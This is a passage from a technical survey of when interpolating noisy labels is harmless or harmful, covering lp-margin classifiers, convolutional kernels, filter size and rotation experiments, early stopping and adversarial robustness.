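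Ignoring logarithms and factors in p, the upper bound on the classifier's directional error is the largest of d^(3p−3)/n^(1.5p), n/d and 1/n. The first is the lost-signal term from regression raised to the power 1.5, so it is smaller than the regression term whenever that term is below 1. Intuitively, shrinking a classifier does not change its direction, whereas shrinking a regression estimate adds error.

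For p = 1.1 and d = n², the error is of order 1/n up to logarithms, compared with n^(−0.7) in regression. The same rate holds for any β above 2 if p is between 1 + κ/log log d and (6β − 2)/(6β − 3). This rate is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. Every classifier that fits all the labels also has an error of at least order n/d, so here too none can reach the rate of 1/n unless d is at least of order n².

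The corresponding classifier for p = 1 matters in practice because boosting methods such as AdaBoost, which combine many simple classifiers, can converge to it. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, found its exact rates for Gaussian features and a sparse signal. When noise flips a constant fraction of the labels, its error rate on new points, measured against the true labels, is of order 1/√log(d/n). The paper was the first to prove that overfitting is benign for this classifier, though the error vanishes very slowly. The directional error is of order 1/log(d/n), the same as the excess error of basis pursuit.

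Without noise, the maximum l1-margin classifier has an error of order (‖w*‖₁²/n)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. This result is more surprising, because basis pursuit recovers a sparse signal exactly from clean data. An upper bound of this order was already known for signals that are not sparse, so sparsity brings almost no gain. For a signal in one coordinate, the error falls like n^(−1/3), while other classifiers achieve a rate close to 1/n. Stojanovic and colleagues explain that some training points lie very close to the true boundary, which gives w* a small margin. The classifier gets a larger margin by tilting away from w*, and so overfits these points even though their labels are correct.

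With d = n² and p = 1.1, the maximum lp-margin classifier trained on partly flipped labels misclassifies a fraction of order n^(−1/2) of new points, up to logarithms. Based on the two papers' results, this classifier should, with enough data, outperform the maximum l1-margin classifier trained on clean labels.

### Experiments

Because the theorems hold only for large n and d, Donhauser and colleagues also ran simulations with n = 100 and d = 5,000, averaging over 50 runs. In regression without noise, p = 1 gave the lowest error. With noise of σ = 1, the best p lay strictly between 1 and 2, close to where statistical bias and variance were equal. The best p moved in the same way in classification when they flipped some of the labels.

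They repeated the classification experiment on a leukemia dataset with 7,070 features and 72 samples, using 100 random splits with 65 samples for training. The best p was again 1 on the original labels, and was between 1 and 2 when they randomly flipped some labels. This suggests that the effect does not depend on Gaussian features or an artificial signal. However, each split left only seven samples for testing, and the original labels may already contain errors.

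Donhauser and colleagues still recommend regularized estimators over interpolation for noisy data. For the sparse signals studied here, the LASSO achieves the minimax rate without requiring d to be as large as n².

Their last experiment tested whether the trade-off extends to nonlinear models. They used convolutional neural tangent kernels, which reproduce the predictions of certain infinitely wide convolutional networks after training. The task was to classify handwritten MNIST digits from 0 to 5 as odd or even, and they repeated it on 50 randomly drawn training sets of 500 images each. Test error rose steadily with the number of convolutional layers on the original labels, but a medium depth worked best when they flipped some of the labels.

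Donhauser and colleagues interpret depth as weakening the inductive bias, which would match the pattern in the linear models. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer the strength of the bias from the error on the original labels, and depth may also change other properties of the kernel. They call the experiment preliminary.

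## Convolutional models: when filter size and rotation make fitting noise harmful

The MNIST experiment suggested that the trade-off extends beyond sparse linear models. *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023), which Yang co-wrote, proved that it does for convolutional kernels, where filter size sets the strength of the inductive bias. Interpolation does not slow how fast the error falls when filters are large, but it usually does when they are small, even though small filters suit the signal better. The group then found a similar pattern in neural networks.

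### Kernel regression and the convolutional kernel

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, a₁·K(x₁, x) + … + a_n·K(x_n, x). The kernel also determines a norm ‖f‖ for functions of this form. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function that minimizes

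(1/n)·Σ(f(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/n)·‖f‖².

The method is equivalent to ridge regression on a long list of nonlinear features, whose variances depend on the kernel. As in the linear case, it approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as λ shrinks to zero, and it works well only if the signal lies in high-variance features.

In *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) showed that kernels treating all directions alike can learn at most low-degree polynomials when the dimension grows like a power of the sample size n, even from noiseless labels. They concluded that high-dimensional kernels need some prior knowledge of the signal, such as its sparsity.

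A convolutional kernel builds in the knowledge that nearby coordinates belong together. Let q now stand for the filter size. The kernel slides a window of q neighbouring coordinates along both inputs, wrapping around at the end, and averages over the d positions:

K(x, x′) = (1/d)·Σ κ(⟨x_(k), x′_(k)⟩/q).

Here x_(k) is the part of x inside the k-th window, and κ is a nonlinear function such as the exponential. Every function this kernel can produce is a sum of terms that each depend on one window, so a small filter strongly biases the model towards functions of local patches.

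### What the theorem says about bias and variance

In the theorem, each of the d input coordinates is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the labels have Gaussian noise. The signal is the product of the first L coordinates. For L = 2, it is x₁x₂, which is 1 if the first two coordinates agree and −1 if they differ.

For such inputs, the kernel's features are products of coordinates that fit inside one window. Ignoring constants, there are about d·q^(l−1) products of l coordinates, which means dq products of two and dq² products of three. All products of the same degree share a roughly fixed amount of variance. A smaller filter allows fewer products, so each one gets more of that variance.

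Let n = d^ℓ and q = d^β, with β between 0 and 1, and let Λ be the larger of λ and 1. Aerni and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors and with high probability,

- the squared statistical bias is (Λ·d·q^(L−1)/n)², and
- the variance is (σ²/Λ)·(q^(−δ) + q^(−(1−δ))),

where δ is the fractional part of (ℓ − 1 − log Λ/log d)/β. The bias rate also requires that L is not too large for the filter size and penalty. The variance does not depend on the signal.

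For the interpolator, Λ = 1. Its bias matches, up to a constant, the bias with an explicit penalty of 1, because the many high-degree products together act like a ridge penalty. The weak features did the same in the earlier linear example.

The interpolator's variance is of order σ²·(m/n + n/M), where m is the number of products at the highest degree that has fewer products than the n samples, and M is the number at the next degree. The first term is the usual noise error of a regression with m features, and the second is the noise error of the minimum l2-norm interpolator with M features. The variance peaks whenever the number of products of some degree is close to n, so it rises and falls repeatedly as the filter shrinks.

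### A worked case

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the theorem with n = d², noise variance σ² = d^(−0.6) and the signal x₁x₂. The interpolator then has squared bias (q/d)², or n^(β−1), and variance n^(−0.3 − (β/2)·min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the fractional part of 1/β. The larger of the two exponents determines the rate of the total error.

Raising the ridge penalty λ increases the bias and either lowers the variance or leaves it unchanged, so raising λ until the two are equal gives the best rate. If the bias already exceeds the variance at λ = 0, no penalty improves the rate. The table gives the resulting exponents, and a more negative exponent means the error falls faster.

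| β | Interpolator's bias | Interpolator's variance | Interpolator's error | Best ridge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.35 | −0.65 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.45 |
| 2/7 | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.47 |

Interpolation is harmless for β of 0.6 and above, where the bias dominates, but harmful at β = 0.35, where the variance dominates. With a million samples at β = 0.35, and ignoring constants, the interpolator's error is about 0.011, compared with about 0.002 for the best ridge estimator.

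The paper's main text describes the ridge estimator as strictly better for every β below 0.6, but the formulas give a tie at β = 0.4. At that value, a mild penalty reduces the noise absorbed by products of four coordinates, but not the equally large amount absorbed by products of three. A penalty strong enough to reduce both makes the bias as large as the variance. The appendix notes that such ties can occur.

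Despite the tie, interpolation seems to be harmful even away from the variance peaks, which lie at β = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the last row of the table, β = 2/7, where the variance is at its lowest between two peaks, and the ridge estimator still has a clearly better rate. Exactly at the peaks, the theorem's probability bound is too weak to be useful.

The interpolator's best exponent is −0.40, at β = 0.4 and 0.6, so it does best with a moderate inductive bias, as with the lp norms. The ridge estimator does even better with smaller filters. In this example, the best approach combines a strong inductive bias with enough regularization to avoid fitting the noise.

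These rates are for large d and can mislead at small sizes. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, β = 0.35 corresponds to a filter of about 5 coordinates. Windows of that size contain only 1,601 different products of coordinates, counting the constant, so the kernel cannot fit 10,000 noisy labels. At d = 1,000 and n = 1 million, with a filter of 11, the kernel has barely enough products to fit the labels.

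### When the best model fits some of the noise

A second theorem describes the training error of the best ridge estimator as a fraction of σ². A value of 1 means the model leaves essentially all the noise unfitted, and 0 means it interpolates. In the worked case, the ratio tends to 1 when β is below 0.6, except at the tie at 0.4, which the formal theorem does not cover. When β is above 0.6, the ratio stays below a constant smaller than 1, so the best model must fit at least a fixed share of the noise.

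This follows from how much noise ridge regression leaves in the residuals. In all but a vanishing share of directions, the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs has eigenvalues of roughly constant size c. The fraction of noise variance left unfitted is therefore about (λ/(c + λ))². With small filters, the best λ grows with d, so this fraction approaches 1. With large filters, the best λ stays bounded because a growing penalty would shrink the signal too much. If λ equals c, for example, a quarter of the noise variance remains in the residuals.

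### Filter size in neural networks

To test whether the pattern holds for networks that learn their own features, Aerni and colleagues generated black 32×32 images, each with ten scattered shapes. The shapes were all circles or all crosses, and the network had to tell which. No shape was larger than 5×5 pixels, so a 5×5 filter could cover any of them. The networks had one convolutional layer with 128 filters. The next layer kept only each filter's strongest response in the image, and two ordinary layers followed. The filter size therefore limited how large a patch could influence each response.

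Each training set had 200 images, and in the noisy version 40 of the labels were wrong. For each filter size, the group trained 15 networks on each of five datasets until the networks fitted every label, then tested them on 100,000 clean images. They compared these networks with the same networks stopped when their test error was lowest, so the comparison shows the most that early stopping could achieve.

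On clean labels, the smallest filter gave the lowest test error, and interpolation did no harm at any filter size. On noisy labels, interpolation was harmless for large filters, but the gap between interpolating and early-stopped networks widened as the filters shrank. At the best stopping point, networks with small filters had fitted none of the wrong labels, while those with large filters had fitted all of them.

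The gap was large for 5×5 filters. In a follow-up with 2,048 filters instead of 128, the interpolating networks misclassified 3.37% of the test images (about 3,400), and the early-stopped ones misclassified 0.005% (about 5).

### Rotated satellite images

The second experiment used EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images showing ten types of land use. Rotating an image does not change its correct label, so a preference for rotation-invariant predictions suits the task. The group strengthened this preference by increasing the number of rotated copies of each training image, from 1 to 12. They gave 20% of the 7,680 original images a wrong label, and all copies of an image shared its label. The models were Wide Residual Networks, a type of deep convolutional network, with 16 layers and about 6 million parameters.

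More rotations lowered the test error when the labels had no noise. With noise, they widened the gap between interpolating and early-stopped networks, and the change was more abrupt than for filter size. Two copies of each image, half a turn apart, were enough to make interpolation harmful. The best early-stopped networks fitted more than half of the wrong labels with a single rotation, but almost none with 12.

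A plausible explanation is that when a rotation-invariant model fits a wrong label at one angle, it makes the same mistake at every other angle. The experiment does not test this directly, however, and extra copies also give the network more labels to fit.

### Is this double descent?

Nikolaou shows in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) that at the double descent peak, where a model can only just fit its training labels, its predictions depend heavily on which sample it was trained on. Regularization helps most near the peak and much less for larger models.

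Double descent could in principle explain both experiments. Smaller filters have fewer parameters, and extra rotations add training examples, so both bring a network closer to the point where it can only just fit the data. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reject it for two reasons. They tuned the training procedure on the hardest cases, and every network ended with a training loss close to zero. They also made the networks much larger, which should have closed the gap if double descent were the cause.

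Doubling the number of 5×5 filters from 1,024 to 2,048 did not close the gap. It only reduced the interpolating networks' error from 3.63% to 3.37%, although the larger network had 578,049 parameters for 200 training images. A network with 512 filters of size 5×5 has about 145,000 parameters, more than the roughly 127,000 of one with 128 filters of size 27×27. Yet early stopping helped the network with small filters and made no difference to the one with large filters. Doubling the width of the EuroSAT networks, to about 24 million parameters, did not change the pattern either. This is good evidence that the number of parameters alone does not explain the gap.

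### How far the results reach

The theorem covers only inputs with coordinates of ±1, because the proof relies on a property that mathematicians have established for few high-dimensional distributions. Aerni and colleagues expect that extending the theorem to other distributions will require new tools. The theorem also covers only fixed kernels, so the evidence for networks that learn features is experimental. Both experiments are small by 2026 standards, and the group deliberately chose tasks whose structure matched the bias they were varying.

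Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested a wider range of networks on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. Images of cats and dogs kept their correct labels, while images of automobiles, which made up a fifth of the data, received random ones. Small or shallow networks did better with early stopping. Larger and deeper convolutional networks, with up to about 700,000 parameters, showed no visible benefit from it, and their test error was lowest after they had fitted all the random labels.

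This fits the claim by Aerni and colleagues that interpolation is harmless for typical networks, whose inductive bias they consider weak. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied size and depth instead of filter size or the number of rotations, so they did not repeat those experiments. They saw the same behaviour when training included data augmentation, so augmentation does not always make interpolation harmful.

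They also solved a kernel model that shows a similar transition. The correct labels follow a linear rule, and a fraction ε of the training labels is random. The kernel has a linear part, which learns the rule, and a higher-order part, which fits the random labels. Early stopping helps exactly when the ratio of the linear part's weight to the higher-order part's weight exceeds

1/(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

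This threshold falls from about 1.06 when 10% of the labels are random to 0.69 when 20% are, so with more noise, a weaker bias toward the linear rule is enough to make interpolation harmful.

The two theories differ on what regularization can achieve. In the linear-rule model, a kernel exactly at the threshold has the lowest test error when it interpolates, and no other kernel in the family has a lower error at any stopping time. With the right ridge penalty, a kernel with a stronger linear part can match that error but not improve on it. In the convolutional example, a small filter with a ridge penalty has a better rate than any interpolator.

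### Adversarial error

Interpolation can also do harm without label noise if the measure of error is adversarial, meaning that someone may slightly alter each test input to make the prediction worse. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved this for linear regression with isotropic Gaussian features and alterations at right angles to the true signal w*. Such alterations increase the error through the part of the estimate that is also at right angles to w*. Ridge regularization shrinks this part faster than it increases the error along w*, so some regularization lowers the adversarial error even when it does not lower the ordinary error. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Yuhong Yang, not Fanny Yang), extend the question to every method that closely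 fits noisy labels, for smooth functions of d variables. Some interpolators achieve the minimax rate for ordinary error, but an adversary can move a test input towards a training point with a noisy label. Once the allowed movement is of order n^(−1/d), roughly the spacing between the n training points, the worst-case error of these methods no longer vanishes as n grows. For slightly larger movements, more data increases this error. In one simulation with 80 training points on the interval from −2 to 2, allowing movements of 0.05 raised the error of an interpolator with the optimal ordinary rate from 0.09 to 0.83, and that of a comparable method that did not interpolate from 0.07 to 0.16.
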